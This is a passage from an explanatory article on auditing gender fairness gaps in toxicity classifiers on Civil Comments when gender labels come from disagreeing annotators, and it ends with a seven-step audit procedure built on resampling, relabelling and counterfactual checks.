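Correcting labels assumes a right answer exists, and some researchers object that annotators' disagreement is often worth keeping. In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) studied two datasets in which annotators judged whether posts were sexist. An expert reviewed 100 posts from each dataset on which annotators disagreed and decided whether the minority's answer was defensible or a mistake. In a dataset of tweets, the minority's answer was defensible in 69% of cases. One common cause of disagreement was compliments that compare women to flowers, which some readers find kind and others sexist.

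Majority votes can also hide uncommon answers. In Pandya and colleagues' other dataset, five types of sexism that are harder to recognise, such as backhanded compliments, made up 10.9% of the labels chosen by majority vote. These types made up 26.1% when the researchers instead used the label that the fewest annotators had chosen.

The objection is weaker for gender labels, because whether a comment mentions a woman is usually less a matter of opinion than whether it is sexist. The 40% of annotators who didn't tick "female" for the comment about the missing little girl weren't expressing a minority view worth preserving. But the objection applies to generic words, implied mentions and insults. Nobody seems to have measured how many contested gender labels in Civil Comments are of each kind.

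An auditor can have readers relabel a sample and separate clear mistakes from labels with more than one defensible answer. The auditor can then correct the mistakes and report the gap twice, once counting the remaining comments as mentioning the gender and once not. If the two gaps differ, the result depends on what counts as mentioning a gender, and more careful labelling won't remove that dependence.

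### A procedure for auditors

1. **State the assignment rule before calculating any gaps.** It should give the threshold and say what happens to ties, blank labels, names, pronouns and generic words. Publish the comment ids in each group so that others can repeat the audit.

2. **Publish the distribution of agreement.** Count the comments at each female and male share, separately for toxic and non-toxic comments and for each number of annotators.

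3. **Treat comments that mention both women and men as their own group.** Such comments are common enough in Civil Comments to study separately. Compare them with the groups that mention only women or only men.

4. **Report base rates and gaps at each agreement level.** Include the number of toxic and non-toxic comments, the gap a perfect classifier would have, and the true positive rate gaps. Keep the classifier, its threshold and the toxicity labels fixed throughout. Tomar left out groups with fewer than 25 people, but 25 toxic comments are too few for a useful true positive rate. If the classifier catches 80% of them, the standard error is 8 points.

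5. **Calculate intervals by resampling both comments and annotators.** Draw a new set of comments at random, allowing repeats, and redraw each comment's votes in the same way. Then assign the groups again and recalculate the gap. After 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the results shows the uncertainty from both sources. A comment with six female votes out of ten stays above a threshold of 0.5 in 83% of redraws. Four votes out of four always produce four again, so for small unanimous panels it is better to draw the underlying share from the Beta distribution described earlier. If individual votes are available, resample whole annotators, because one careless person may have labelled many comments.

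6. **Relabel a random sample from every group, including unanimous comments and the background.** Use at least two readers who can't see the classifier's scores or the original votes. Publish the corrected and uncorrected gaps together, as TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend. If relabelling isn't possible, report how few wrong labels would remove the gap.

7. **Report a causal gap beside the statistical one.** Calculate it for the same comments at each agreement level, comparing an all-female version of each comment with an all-male one. Check a sample of the swapped comments by hand and leave out phrases like "straw woman".
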